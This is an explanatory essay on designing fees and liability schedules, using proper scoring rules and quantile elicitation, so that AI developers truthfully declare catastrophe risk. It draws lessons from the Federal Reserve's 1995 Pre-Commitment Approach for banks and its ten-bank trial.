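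The quadratic pair is weak at low probabilities. Under it, the extra cost of a false declaration is k(q − p)²/2, which depends only on the gap in percentage points. A developer that believes 0.1% and declares 0.01% understates its risk tenfold, but because the gap is less than a tenth of a point, the lie costs only $405,000. On the logarithmic list, the same lie costs about $14 million. To match that with the quadratic pair, the regulator would need a k about 35 times larger, and each declared point would then remove about $350 billion of liability. If most developers believe their risk is well under 1%, the logarithmic list is the better choice for those that can pay, and the quadratic pair gives the rest only a weak incentive to be honest.

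### Scoring rules

Forecasting researchers solved the same problem decades ago. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain may have reasons to report a different number. A scoring rule pays the forecaster an amount that depends on the forecast and on whether it rains, and the rule is proper if reporting one's real belief gives the highest expected payment. Gneiting and Raftery trace the quadratic rule to Brier in 1950 and the logarithmic rule to Good in 1952. By the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers were developing such rules for meteorology, economics and psychology.

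A truthful schedule is a proper scoring rule with the payments reversed. The forecaster loses the fee if the event does not happen, and the fee plus the liability if it does. The quadratic pair is Brier's rule, apart from its scale and the constant L0. The pair with the proportional fee is very nearly the logarithmic rule. The exact logarithmic version has a fee of −k ln(1 − q) and a liability of L0 + k ln((1 − q)/q). At a declared 1%, its fee is $100.5 million, compared with a proportional fee of $100 million. Both versions are truthful, but the proportional fee is easier to print on a form.

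Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that all proper rules for events with finitely many outcomes have the same underlying form, which Liu and Saona restate in terms of a curve and the straight lines that support it. For a developer, the curve shows the lowest expected cost available at each true probability p. Each row of the price list is a straight line on that graph, because its expected cost equals the fee when p is zero and rises with p at a rate equal to the liability. The curve follows the lowest of these lines at each p, so it bends downwards. The schedule is truthful if the line for each declaration q touches the curve at p = q.

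A regulator can use the theorem in reverse by drawing any curve that bends downwards and taking the fee and the liability at each point from the line that touches the curve there. Each such curve gives a truthful schedule, so there are infinitely many.

Applied to fees and liabilities, a result that Schervish published in 1989 and Gneiting and Raftery restate shows that every smooth truthful schedule has F′(q) = q·w(q) and L′(q) = −w(q) for some positive weight w(q). The remaining choice is the weight, which is the strength of the incentive at each level of risk. It is constant in the quadratic pair and equals k/q in the logarithmic one. A regulator that mainly wanted to distinguish a developer with a 0.1% risk from one with a 1% risk could put most of the weight between those two figures.

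Intuition is a poor guide to choosing a rule. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the linear score, which rewards forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened. They note that this score is intuitively appealing but not proper, because it encourages forecasters to exaggerate whatever they consider most likely. Their example concerns forecasts of a continuous quantity, but the linear fee and liability fail in much the same way.

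### Paying a developer to investigate

A truthful schedule gives a developer some reason to study its own risk before declaring. Suppose a developer believes its risk is 1%, but knows that a thorough study would move its estimate to 0.2% or 1.8%, with equal probability. Without the study, it declares 1% and expects to pay $561 million on the logarithmic price list. With the study, it would declare whichever figure it found and pay an average of $524 million. The developer would therefore spend up to about $37 million on the study. Under the quadratic pair with k at $1 trillion, it would spend up to $32 million.

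The linear pair fails completely at getting an honest number, but it gives a developer a much stronger reason to pay for the study. If the liability starts at $50 billion and falls to zero at a maximum declaration of 5%, with the fee still at $100 million per percentage point, a developer that believes the risk is 1% expects to pay $500 million whatever it declares. After the study, depending on the result, it would either declare zero and expect to pay $100 million or declare 5% and pay $500 million, an average of $300 million. It would therefore spend up to $200 million on the study.

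This is an instance of a general result. Liu and Saona look for the rule that gives a forecaster the strongest reason to do costly research on a yes-or-no event when payments must stay within fixed bounds. The best rule effectively offers two options, one for beliefs above the forecaster's starting estimate and one for beliefs below it. All reports on the same side of that estimate earn the same payments, so the forecaster has no reason to be precise. Earlier work had found that the same kind of rule was best for risk-neutral forecasters.

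A regulator that wants an exact figure therefore has to accept a weaker incentive for the developer to investigate. The two-option rule also requires the regulator to know the developer's starting estimate, which it does not. If the dividing line were at 1% and the developer started at 0.1%, a study that might move the estimate to 0.02% or 0.18% would never change the developer's choice, so the developer would have no financial reason to commission it.

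### Why a flat multiplier fails

A simpler penalty would multiply the damages, say by 3, whenever the harm exceeds the risk the developer declared. If the declared risk is a probability, this rule makes every developer declare the lowest probability possible.

The difficulty is deciding what to compare the harm with. If a catastrophe does $10 billion of damage, a developer that declared a 1% probability has declared an expected loss of $100 million. A 5% declaration implies $500 million, and a 50% declaration implies $5 billion. The actual damage exceeds all of these amounts, so every developer that declared less than 100% would owe $30 billion, and only the fee would depend on the declaration.

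The regulator could instead apply the multiplier only when the declared probability was false, but a single catastrophe can't establish that. Suppose that out of every 100 developers declaring 0.1%, 99 are right and one poses a 5% risk. If one of them causes a catastrophe, the chance that it was the developer posing the 5% risk is about a third. A court that applied the multiplier would probably be punishing a developer that had declared correctly. Even proof that the risk had been 5% would not show that the developer knew it.

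A flat multiplier can work for income tax because an auditor can find the true figure, whereas no audit can uncover a developer's belief about a disaster in the same way. *Audits or Distortions* (Zilberman, 2011) models an audit that uncovers a business owner's actual profits, after which the owner pays a fixed multiple of the tax evaded. The penalty therefore grows with the amount evaded, and evasion stops being profitable once the chance of an audit reaches one divided by the multiple. A multiplier of 3, for example, requires auditing one owner in three.

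A scoring rule doesn't require anyone to identify a lie. The computer scientist Aaron Roth's lecture *Incentivizing Truthful Forecasting with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) introduces such rules as a way to contract with an expert about an event "we will only observe once". A dishonest developer owes the same sum as an honest one that declared the same figure, but it thought it more likely that it would owe it.

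A regulator that preferred damage multipliers could still use them, provided the multiplier changed with the declared probability. For a catastrophe that does exactly $10 billion in damage, the imaginary developer's price list is equivalent to multiplying the damages by 3.0 at a declared probability of 5%, by 4.6 at 1% and by 6.9 at 0.1%.

### Countervailing incentives

In most models of regulation, a firm always gains by exaggerating its costs, or always gains by hiding something. Under countervailing incentives, whether a firm is tempted to overstate or understate its private information depends on what the truth is (Aguirre and Beitia, 2014, *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*). *Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (Lewis and Sappington, 1989) gave the first analysis of such incentives.

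Lewis and Sappington's example is a regulated firm that privately knows its costs, where a higher marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) goes with a lower fixed cost. A firm that claims a high marginal cost can justify a higher price, but the claim also implies a low fixed cost and so a smaller payment to cover it. On balance, firms with low marginal costs are tempted to overstate them and firms with high marginal costs to understate them. The inverse schedule produces the same pattern among AI developers, where low-risk developers overstate their risk, high-risk developers understate it and one in the middle tells the truth. Under the linear pair, low-risk developers are tempted to understate their risk and high-risk developers to overstate it.

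Aguirre and Beitia prove that countervailing incentives arise when the temptations to overstate and to understate exactly cancel for some firm between the extremes. Almost any fee that rises with the declared probability, combined with liability that falls with it, will meet that condition. For every developer to report truthfully, the two temptations must cancel for all of them.

To achieve this, the regulator in Lewis and Sappington's model has to distort what the firms produce, let some of them keep extra profit, and offer identical terms to a middle range of firms. No later event depends on a firm's private information, so the regulator cannot make payments conditional on such an event.

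*On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design* (Danau and Vinella, 2016) describes a 1988 result by Riordan and Sappington about an agent whose private information is correlated with a signal that later becomes public. The person hiring the agent can offer each type of agent a lottery that rewards it for one signal and punishes it for the others. With suitable lotteries, the outcome can be as good as if the information had been public from the start. A schedule of fees and liability that leads AI developers to declare their risk truthfully uses the same device, with the catastrophe or its absence as the signal. The paper also studies what happens when a limit on liability restricts the punishments. For a developer, that limit would be its collectible assets.

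### Insurance contracts for AI agents

Chen (2026) applies similar ideas to AI in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*. The proposed insurance is for companies that let AI agents take actions with financial consequences, such as issuing refunds. The company declares which model it runs, and the contract charges more for the actions of a less reliable one, so a company could save money by declaring a more reliable model than the one it runs.

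In Chen's scheme, the insurer deters false declarations by comparing the agent's record with what the declared model should produce and fining the company if they don't match. The fine must be at least the gain from lying divided by the chance of detection. In Chen's example, an agent issues $1,000 of refunds, and the contract charges 50% of that sum for the reliable model and 70% for the unreliable one. Declaring the reliable model while using the unreliable one therefore saves $200. If the insurer would detect the lie 30% of the time, the fine must be at least $667. Chen also proves that no finite fine can deter a profitable lie that the insurer has no chance of detecting.

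This method differs from a scoring rule because an honest company never pays the fine. It suits an agent that handles thousands of refunds, since the insurer soon has a record to examine. The same arithmetic applies to catastrophes if the catastrophe, rather than detection, triggers the penalty. Suppose the only permitted declarations are 0.1% and 1%. A developer that believes the risk is 1% saves $90 million in fees by declaring 0.1%, and by its own estimate has a 1% chance of owing the extra liability. The lower declaration must therefore carry at least $9 billion more liability.

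Unlike Chen's fine, this extra liability also falls on developers that honestly declared 0.1%, so it can't be too large. If it were above $90 billion, a developer that believed 0.1% would pay the higher fee to avoid it. Any amount between $9 billion and $90 billion would keep both developers honest, and the logarithmic list sets it at $23 billion. The range shrinks as the permitted declarations get closer together. Between 1% and 1.01%, the difference in liability has to be between $99 million and $100 million, and if developers may declare any figure, only the slope that the condition requires will work.

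Chen also considers companies that split their activity to avoid charges. In one example, each account has a free allowance of $100, so a company that spreads $1,000 of refunds over ten accounts pays nothing. Chen's contract adds the accounts together and charges $500. On the logarithmic price list, a solvent developer would have no reason to split. Dividing a developer with a 1% risk into two companies with 0.5% each would raise the expected total from $561 million to $630 million, because each company would owe more after a catastrophe than the undivided developer would. Developers would instead have a reason to merge. Two that each believe their risk is 1% expect to pay $1,121 million between them, but as one company declaring 2% they would expect to pay about $982 million. Every truthful schedule that charges no fee for a declared risk of zero favours mergers in this way, and a competition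 authority might object.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes the nearest thing to a scoring rule in AI regulation. A company that deploys an AI system declares the mix of situations in which people will use it, and an auditor tests the system on that mix. This gives the company a reason to declare mostly easy situations, so a regulator compares the declared mix with actual use and charges a penalty based on the quadratic scoring rule. Because passing the audit is valuable, no finite penalty makes the company exactly honest, but a larger penalty reduces how much it can gain from a false declaration. The proposal has been tested only on synthetic data. Its regulator would also have far more evidence than a regulator of catastrophe risk, because it could score each declaration against every logged use of the system.

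## What does a declared maximum loss reveal?

A flat multiplier fails for a declared probability because nobody can compare actual harm with a probability. It is easy to compare actual harm with a declared maximum loss, D, since both are in dollars.

Suppose the developer declares a maximum loss of D dollars, pays a fee of f on each dollar declared, and owes m dollars for each dollar of harm above D. If X is the year's harm, the developer's expected cost is fD plus m times the average amount by which X exceeds D. Ordinary compensation to victims again does not affect the choice of D.

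### How the developer chooses D

Declaring one more dollar costs the developer f for certain. It saves m dollars if the harm goes above D and nothing otherwise, so the average saving is m × P(X > D), where P(X > D) is the chance that harm exceeds the declaration. The developer keeps raising D while the saving is larger than the fee, and stops where

P(X > D) = f/m.

A declared maximum loss is the amount of harm that the developer believes it has an f/m chance of exceeding, so it is a quantile rather than a true maximum. The regulator sets that chance when it sets the fee and the penalty.

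Alder, a hypothetical developer, estimates that its chance of causing more than $x billion of harm in a year is 1%/x², for x of at least 1. That means a 1% chance of more than $1 billion of harm and a 0.01% chance of more than $10 billion. Alder expects no smaller accidents. If f is 0.5% and m is 5, then f/m is 0.1%. Alder's best declaration is $D billion, where 1%/D² = 0.1%, so it should declare about $3.2 billion.

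| Declared maximum loss | Fee | Expected penalty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $50 million | $55 million |
| $2 billion | $10 million | $25 million | $35 million |
| $3.2 billion | $16 million | $16 million | **$32 million** |
| $5 billion | $25 million | $10 million | $35 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $5 million | $55 million |

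The fee and penalty above amount to a scoring rule, which is a formula for grading forecasts. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) describes the rule that forecasters usually recommend for quantiles, which penalizes a forecast at one rate for each unit it is too high and at another for each unit it is too low. Here, the developer pays f for each dollar it declares beyond the actual harm. For each dollar of harm it leaves undeclared, it pays m − f more than if it had declared that dollar.

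The penalty has to apply only to the harm above D if a regulator is to infer from a declaration how likely the developer is to exceed it. If the multiplier applied to all of the harm once it passed D, as in the earlier example where $4 billion of harm cost $12 billion, that chance would differ between developers. With the same f and m, Alder would declare $4 billion, which it has a 0.06% chance of exceeding. A developer whose risk falls off faster, at 1%/x⁴, would declare $2.4 billion, which it has a 0.03% chance of exceeding.

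### Same declaration, different danger

The scheme reveals one point on the developer's loss distribution (the probabilities the developer assigns to every possible amount of harm). That point doesn't reveal the average harm or how bad the harm beyond D would be.

A second hypothetical developer, Birch, has the same risks as Alder up to $3.2 billion of harm, but any accident at Birch that exceeds that amount runs out of control and does $1 trillion of harm. Birch also declares about $3.2 billion and pays the same $16 million fee, but its average annual harm is about $990 million, compared with $20 million for Alder.

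The penalty would make up for this if Birch could pay the roughly $5 trillion it would owe after its disaster, but no developer could. If each developer had $40 billion in collectible assets, Birch would declare about $2.2 billion, less than Alder's $3.0 billion. Birch would lose everything in a trillion-dollar disaster under either declaration, so only its smaller accidents give it a reason to raise D.

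The regulator can make the penalty grow more slowly without changing which quantile it learns. Gneiting restates a theorem that lets the regulator apply the same increasing function to the declaration and the harm before applying the two rates. If that function is a logarithm, the developer pays a fixed amount for each doubling of D and owes another for each doubling of harm above D. If the regulator sets the logarithmic rates to match the original ones at Alder's declaration, Alder would owe a penalty of about $55 billion for $100 billion of harm, instead of $484 billion. A developer with $40 billion could pay the full penalty for harm of up to about $40 billion, compared with about $11 billion under the original penalty. This helps with large accidents but not with Birch's.

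### When the best declaration is zero

Rare catastrophes create a worse problem. If the developer believes the chance of causing any harm is below f/m, even the first declared dollar costs more than it saves, so its best declaration is zero.

A third developer, Cedar, has a 0.09% annual chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and no other risk. Declaring $1 trillion would cost it $5 billion in fees. Declaring zero would bring an expected penalty of $4.5 billion, so Cedar declares zero even if it could pay the penalty in full. Its average annual harm is $900 million, 45 times Alder's, but a regulator that ranked developers by D would consider it the safest of the three.

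When a developer faces only one possible disaster, its expected cost is linear in D, as it was under the linear fee and liability. It therefore declares either nothing or the whole loss. Cedar would declare $1 trillion whether the true probability was 0.11% or 5%, so its declaration would show only whether it believed the probability was above or below 0.1%.

Doubling the multiplier to 10 lowers f/m to 0.05% and reverses the ranking. Alder then declares $4.5 billion, and Cedar would declare $1 trillion if it could pay. Kobayakawa (1998), in *Designing Incentive-Compatible Regulation in Banking*, found the same effect in a scheme of this form for banks. When one bank has more small losses and another has more large ones, the penalty rate determines which declares more. Kobayakawa suggests keeping the penalty rate in a range where the riskier bank declares more, or offering banks a menu in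 which each declaration has its own penalty rate. The regulator would first need extensive information about the banks' risks to do either. In one of the three cases Kobayakawa examines, the menu does no better than a single well-chosen rate.

A regulator could instead make f/m so small that hardly any developer's chance of disaster would fall below it. To get a positive declaration from a developer with a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, the regulator could keep m at 5 and charge less than $50,000 per declared billion. Declaring $1 trillion would then cost just under $50 million. But a developer with only $40 billion to lose would still declare zero, because a one in 100,000 chance of losing it is an expected loss of $400,000.

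A more extreme quantile is also harder to estimate, even for an honest developer. The Federal Reserve Board's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995), which put the bank scheme out for comment, warned that even the loss a bank should exceed only 1% of the time "simply cannot be estimated with much precision". Banks have long records of trading gains and losses, but an AI developer would have to estimate a loss ten or a thousand times less likely with no record of catastrophes.

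### Averages, and losses beyond the quantile

A regulator might prefer to ask for a statistic other than a quantile. A statistic is elicitable if some payment rule makes the honest figure cheaper to declare than any other. Gneiting shows that averages, like quantiles, are elicitable.

The regulator can reuse the quadratic fee and liability, replacing the probability with the declared average annual harm, a. Suppose the fee is a² ÷ $100 million and the developer owes 3 − a ÷ $50 million dollars for each dollar of harm. Alder's honest estimate is $20 million. If it declares that figure, it pays a $4 million fee and owes $2.60 per dollar of harm, so it expects to pay $56 million in total. Declaring $2 million would raise the expected total to about $59 million, and declaring $60 million would raise it to $72 million.

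An average depends on both the chance and the size of a disaster, so on a larger scale Cedar would also declare a positive figure under this rule if it could pay. But the average is the same for a developer that does $20 million of damage every year and one that has a 0.002% chance each year of doing $1 trillion.

Financial regulators often want expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. At the 0.1% level, it is the average harm in the worst one in every thousand possible years. This is $6.3 billion for Alder and nearly $1 trillion for Birch, so expected shortfall shows a difference that D does not. But Gneiting proves that expected shortfall is not elicitable on its own.

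No payment rule can always make a developer's honest expected shortfall its cheapest declaration. Suppose one engineer believes there is a 0.2% annual chance of a $10 billion disaster, and another believes there is a 0.05% chance of a $20 billion one. Expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst thousandth of years, is $10 billion under either belief. (In the second case, half of those years bring $20 billion of harm and half bring none.) A rule that worked would make $10 billion the cheapest declaration under both beliefs. It would also make $10 billion the cheapest for a manager who thought the engineers equally likely to be right, since the manager's expected cost is the average of theirs. But the manager's honest figure is $12.5 billion. Combining the two beliefs gives a 0.025% chance of a $20 billion disaster and a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion one, and the worst thousandth of years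 contains all of the $20 billion disasters and three-quarters of the $10 billion ones.

Having the developer declare the quantile as well solves the problem. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that some payment rules make it cheapest to declare both numbers honestly, if the average loss is finite and the quantile is unique. Earlier researchers had conjectured that such rules were generally impossible.

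The two figures work together because of a relationship that *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) uses to define expected shortfall. In the scheme for D, a developer's lowest possible expected cost equals f times its expected shortfall. For Alder, that is 0.5% of $6.3 billion, or $32 million. Once the developer has chosen its best D, learning its expected shortfall only requires learning its average bill, and averages are elicitable. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) suggests forecasting expected shortfall in the same two steps, first fixing the quantile and then estimating an ordinary average beyond it.

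Under one such rule, the developer declares D and an expected shortfall, s. The regulator works out the bill for D as before, multiplies it by 2 − (s ÷ $10 billion), and adds a fee of 0.5% of s² ÷ $20 billion. The multiplier doesn't depend on D, so as long as it stays positive, the developer still wants to declare the D that makes the bill lowest on average. Alder expects to pay $53 million if it declares both figures honestly, and $56 million if it declares the right D but understates s as $3.2 billion.

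With a larger scale, this rule would also solve the problem of Cedar's zero. Cedar would declare a D of zero and an expected shortfall of $900 billion, which would reveal the risk that D leaves out. But the incentive again depends on a penalty of trillions of dollars that Cedar could not pay.

No rule can elicit a developer's true maximum, the smallest amount that it is certain the harm will not exceed. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove this in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, and show that, under mild conditions, asking for any finite number of other statistics alongside the maximum doesn't help. If a developer sees a one in a billion chance that its models will do $1 trillion of harm, and is otherwise sure that they will do no more than $10 billion, its true maximum is $1 trillion. Under the scheme for D with a multiplier of 5, declaring $10 billion instead would add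 about $5,000 to its expected penalty and take nearly $5 billion off its fee.

### Declaring a probability at several thresholds

The regulator can also set thresholds of harm itself and ask the developer for the probability of reaching each one. Whether harm reaches $10 billion is a yes-or-no event, so any truthful schedule for a single probability works for that threshold. If each threshold has its own truthful schedule and the developer pays the sum, honest reporting is cheapest at every threshold and therefore overall.

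| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared maximum loss, if penalties are collectible | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $0 |
| Chance of at least $1 billion | 1% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Chance of at least $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.098% | 0.09% |
| Chance of at least $100 billion | 0.0001% | 0.098% | 0.09% |
| Chance of at least $1 trillion | 0.000001% | 0.098% | 0.09% |
| Average annual harm | $20 million | $990 million | $900 million |

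The four probabilities show differences that the single dollar figure did not. Birch and Cedar are each roughly a thousand times as likely as Alder to cause $100 billion in harm.

A regulator could get similar information by asking for several values of D, each with its own ratio of fee to penalty. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) notes that adding up separate payments works here too, and Fissler and Ziegel prove that, under some technical conditions, it is the only method that works for a set of quantiles. The two approaches converge as the regulator adds more questions. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) explains that a standard score for a whole distribution can be built either from all of its quantiles or from the probabilities at all thresholds.

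People seem to find it a little easier to work with fixed thresholds than with fixed probabilities. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared judging probabilities for fixed values with judging values for fixed probabilities. The first method was slightly but consistently better on accuracy, precision and whether the answers were in a possible order. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. With fixed thresholds, the developer also doesn't have to pick a dollar figure for a one-in-a-thousand year.

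The regulator still has to choose the fee scale, k, for each threshold. Suppose it uses the logarithmic schedule and sets k equal to the threshold, from $1 billion at the lowest to $1 trillion at the highest. The fees for honest declarations then roughly follow average harm, at $11 million for Alder, $1.1 billion for Birch and $1.0 billion for Cedar. But Birch would owe about $7.7 trillion after its disaster. If k is instead $500 million at every threshold, none of the three would owe more than $23 billion after a trillion-dollar disaster, an amount that a developer with $40 billion could pay. The fees are then $5 million for Alder, $6.5 million for Birch and $1.8 million for Cedar, so Cedar pays less than Alder. With this lower k, all three developers declare honest probabilities, but their fees bear almost no relation to the harm they might do.

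The incentive to declare honestly also weakens at the highest thresholds. With k at $500 million, Alder's fee for honestly declaring its one in 100 million chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is $5, and understating that chance tenfold costs it about $7 on average. A larger k would raise both sums, but Brehmer and Strokorb show that every proper scoring rule has this problem, even if a developer declares its entire loss distribution. For any honest declaration, there is another that has almost the same expected score but a far worse extreme tail.

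## What happened when firms were asked to declare their own figures?

In July 1995 the Federal Reserve asked for comment on letting each bank declare the most it would lose on its trading over the next few months. The bank would have to hold that much capital, meaning shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. If it lost more than it had declared, regulators would penalise it. This Pre-Commitment Approach is the closest precedent for an AI developer declaring a maximum loss. Ten large banks tried it for a year without real penalties, but regulators never adopted it. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, used a related scheme for well over a decade to help set what electricity and gas networks could charge.

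### Why the Federal Reserve wanted banks to choose

Regulators were then preparing two ways to set capital for trading risk. One was a fixed charge on each kind of asset. The other was to let the bank use its own computer model to estimate a ten-day loss that it should exceed less than 1% of the time, and to require capital of at least three times that amount. Parkinson (1998), in *Commentary*, notes that the choice of three was arbitrary.

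The Federal Reserve Board considered the model-based rules a clear improvement on fixed charges, but argued that a model captures only part of what a bank knows about its risk. How much a bank loses over three months also depends on how soon its managers notice that a bet is going wrong and how quickly its traders can get out of it. Managers could account for this when choosing a commitment. Banks would also have a reason to improve their controls, because they could then commit less capital.

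Regulators also struggle to check a bank's model. The Board warned that statistical tests of a bank's past results have little power to catch a model that substantially underestimates the largest losses. Under the Pre-Commitment Approach, supervisors could still ask managers how they would keep losses within the commitment, but would not have to approve a formula.

The proposal had no fee, but a higher declaration would cost a bank money because it would have to hold more capital. As with a declared maximum loss, the ratio of that cost to the fine would determine how likely the bank was to exceed its declaration. If a dollar of capital cost one cent a quarter and the fine was one dollar for each dollar of excess loss, the bank would declare an amount it had a 1% chance of exceeding. A bank whose capital cost two cents would declare an amount it had a 2% chance of exceeding, so a regulator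 couldn't compare the two declarations without knowing both banks' capital costs. An AI regulator would avoid this difficulty by setting the fee itself.

The Board thought the penalty should grow with the excess loss. It favoured fines because everyone could see what they cost, and suggested that banks might pay them into the deposit insurance fund. Regulators could instead demand more capital or restrict a bank's trading, though a bank barred from profitable trades for long would probably lose its best traders. Publicity might also serve as a penalty, by lowering a bank's share price and raising its borrowing costs. Some banks might commit too much capital to avoid embarrassment. Others might commit less because a large commitment could make investors think they were taking large risks.

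### Penalties that a bank might escape

The Board wanted to be able to suspend penalties during extreme market swings, so that banks could keep trading when it was most needed. It said that regulators should not do so just because a penalty would be very costly for one bank. It also asked whether the prospect of a waiver would weaken the incentive. By the arithmetic above, it would, because a bank that expected regulators to waive half of all fines would choose a commitment it had a 2% rather than a 1% chance of exceeding. Banks tend to make their largest losses when markets are in turmoil, which is also when a waiver is most likely.

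Insolvency was a harder problem. The Board admitted that a bank "would not necessarily be concerned about penalties" that regulators would impose only if it failed. It asked whether limiting the approach to banks with enough capital would solve this, and whether even those banks should use it if trading was their main source of risk.

An AI developer would be a poor candidate on both counts. Trading losses are usually a small part of a large bank's risk, so a bank whose losses exceed its commitment can pay a fine and keep operating. A catastrophe that exceeded an AI developer's declaration could easily cost more than the developer owned.

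### A year's trial at ten banks

The New York Clearing House, an association of large banks, organised a trial from October 1996 to September 1997. *Pilot Exercise* (Considine, 1998) reports that ten banks took part, including Citicorp, J.P. Morgan, Fuji Bank and Swiss Bank Corporation. Before each quarter, every bank told its regulators how much capital it would commit, and afterwards it reported its trading result. The banks assumed that the only penalty for exceeding a commitment would be having to disclose that they had done so.

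No bank exceeded its commitment. The table shows each bank's lowest and highest quarterly trading profit as a multiple of the capital it committed.

| Bank | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 3.79 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 1.81 | 2.92 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 1.12 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 5.11 | 6.60 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 1.99 |

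All forty results were profits, so, as Parkinson points out, every bank would have passed the test even if it had committed no capital. The banks acknowledged that markets had been only moderately volatile and that trading had generally gone well. They said the turmoil of October 1997 gave them no reason to change how they set their commitments, but the trial had ended the month before.

A breach was also less likely because the banks counted brokerage fees and the margins they earned from dealing with customers, along with gains and losses on their own positions. A bank that earned $100 million from customers and committed $50 million could lose $150 million on its positions before it reached its limit. The Board had asked whether customer income should count and whether anyone could separate it reliably. An AI regulator would face a similar choice about which harms to count, though it would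 have no reason to subtract a developer's profits from those harms.

Even with real fines and rougher markets, forty results would have been too few to show much about whether the banks were honest. Suppose each bank had committed an amount that it had a 1% chance of exceeding each quarter. If the results were independent, the chance of no breaches in forty results would be 67%. If every bank had understated its risk and had a 3% chance of exceeding its commitment, the chance of no breaches would still be 30%. Banks also tend to do well or badly at the same time, so forty results from ten banks contain less information than forty independent ones.

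A trial with AI developers would be even less informative, because one year without a catastrophe at ten developers is no better evidence than ten years without a catastrophe at a single developer.

### Were the commitments too low?

The banks' commitments were generally well below the capital they estimated the model-based rules would require. The Clearing House had planned to publish the comparison for each bank but could not, because regulators approved the banks' models at different times. The banks compared the figures informally and concluded that the multiplier of three was too high.

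Parkinson agreed that three was too high for some portfolios, so the banks may well have been right. But the trial had no fines and hardly any consequences for committing the wrong amount, so the banks had no financial reason to commit more. They were also arguing for the new approach to replace the model-based rules, and low commitments helped their case. The results therefore can't distinguish honest banks from banks that wanted lower requirements.

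The differences between banks are also hard to interpret. Considine describes Bank 9's ratios as generally five times Bank 4's, but in the published figures they are about seven to twelve times as high. The banks attributed such differences to their portfolios, risk appetites, earnings from customers and views of what regulatory capital was for. They didn't share their underlying data with one another, and said they would like to know whether regulators could explain the differences better.

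If the banks disagreed about what the capital was for, their commitments may not have been comparable. One bank might have committed enough to cover a bad quarter, and another enough to cover the worst quarter in a century. A fine would have given them a more definite basis for choosing an amount, because each bank would have had to weigh a known penalty against the cost of capital. Without a fine, each bank had to decide for itself which losses were too unlikely to cover.

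The trial showed that large banks could choose a figure every quarter and report it on time. The banks also said that having to choose made them think harder about the purpose of capital. An AI trial could usefully test the same things.

### Would fines stop a bank from gambling?

Economists studied the fines that the trial left out. Kupiec and O'Brien, who had developed the scheme at the Federal Reserve, modelled it in *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (1997). In their model, a bank takes insured deposits and pays the same insurance premium however much risk it takes. The shareholders keep the profit if the bank's bets succeed, but the insurer pays the depositors if the bets fail badly enough, so the shareholders can gain from a gamble that is worth nothing on average.

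A fine makes such gambles less attractive, but only while the bank can pay it. If a bank has no profitable loans to make and can place bets of any size, it can choose one so risky that it either makes a very large profit or goes bankrupt. Kupiec and O'Brien prove that, in a version of the model where raising capital costs nothing, the fine does not deter this bank at all.

Under more realistic assumptions, a fine's effect depends on its size. One hypothetical bank has $200 in insured deposits and pays $1.93 for insurance. Without regulation, it pays out all its capital to shareholders and invests $68 in risky securities, which makes the insurance worth $9.41 to it. A fine of one dollar per dollar of excess loss lowers that value to $6.04 but doesn't change the bank's investments. A fine of two dollars per dollar makes the bank give up the risky securities and keep $27 of its capital, which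 lowers the insurance's value to $1.15.

Kupiec and O'Brien also added up the results for twelve hypothetical banks with different lending opportunities. Without regulation, the insurance was worth a total of $69 to the banks. A fine of one dollar per dollar of excess loss reduced this to about $21, a two-dollar fine to about $11 and a three-dollar fine to about $10. Fines worked well for most of the banks, but a few kept gambling. These tended to be banks whose best loans used only a small part of their deposits, leaving plenty of money for risky securities.

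A bank might also move its risk into assets that the fine doesn't cover. Kupiec and O'Brien give the example of a bank that replaces securities in its trading account with an equally risky loan, which leaves the bank no safer. An AI developer could do something similar if the scheme covered its released models but not the ones it used internally.

### How large would the fines have to be?

Marshall and Venkataraman (1997), in *Bank Capital Standards for Market Risk*, were more optimistic. In their model, each bank has a franchise value, the part of its value that disappears if it fails, such as its relationships with customers. A bank with a high franchise value always takes as little risk as it can to protect it, while a bank with a low franchise value always takes as much as it can. The regulator's main task is to make the second kind of bank take as little risk as the first.

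A fixed capital requirement can do this for any bank with some franchise value, but the requirement may have to be very large. If a bank's franchise value is a tenth of its trading portfolio, the requirement is 85% of the portfolio. Under the Pre-Commitment Approach, the same bank needs a fine of less than a quarter of the excess loss. When the franchise value is as large as the portfolio, the best fine is 3.2% of the excess loss.

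Marshall and Venkataraman repeated the comparison with 250 random sets of assumptions. Fines failed to make a bank play safe only when its franchise value was low and its loans were in very poor condition. Among the banks that responded to fines, a fixed capital requirement was better for society in only two cases. The results support the Board's suggestion that weak banks should not be allowed to use the approach.

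They also tested a version in which the fine could never bankrupt the bank. This worked at least as well for banks that responded to it, although the rate had to be higher. For the bank whose franchise value equalled its portfolio, the best rate rose from 3.2% to 11.9%. Unlike a waiver, this limit is stated in the rules in advance, so a bank can't hope for more leniency than the rules allow.

The model assumes, however, that the regulator already knows each bank's franchise value and the quality of its loans, so it can set a different fine for each bank, and the bank can hide only how much risk it takes. Kupiec and O'Brien thought that, in practice, a regulator would need to know a bank as well as an insider does to set such fines.

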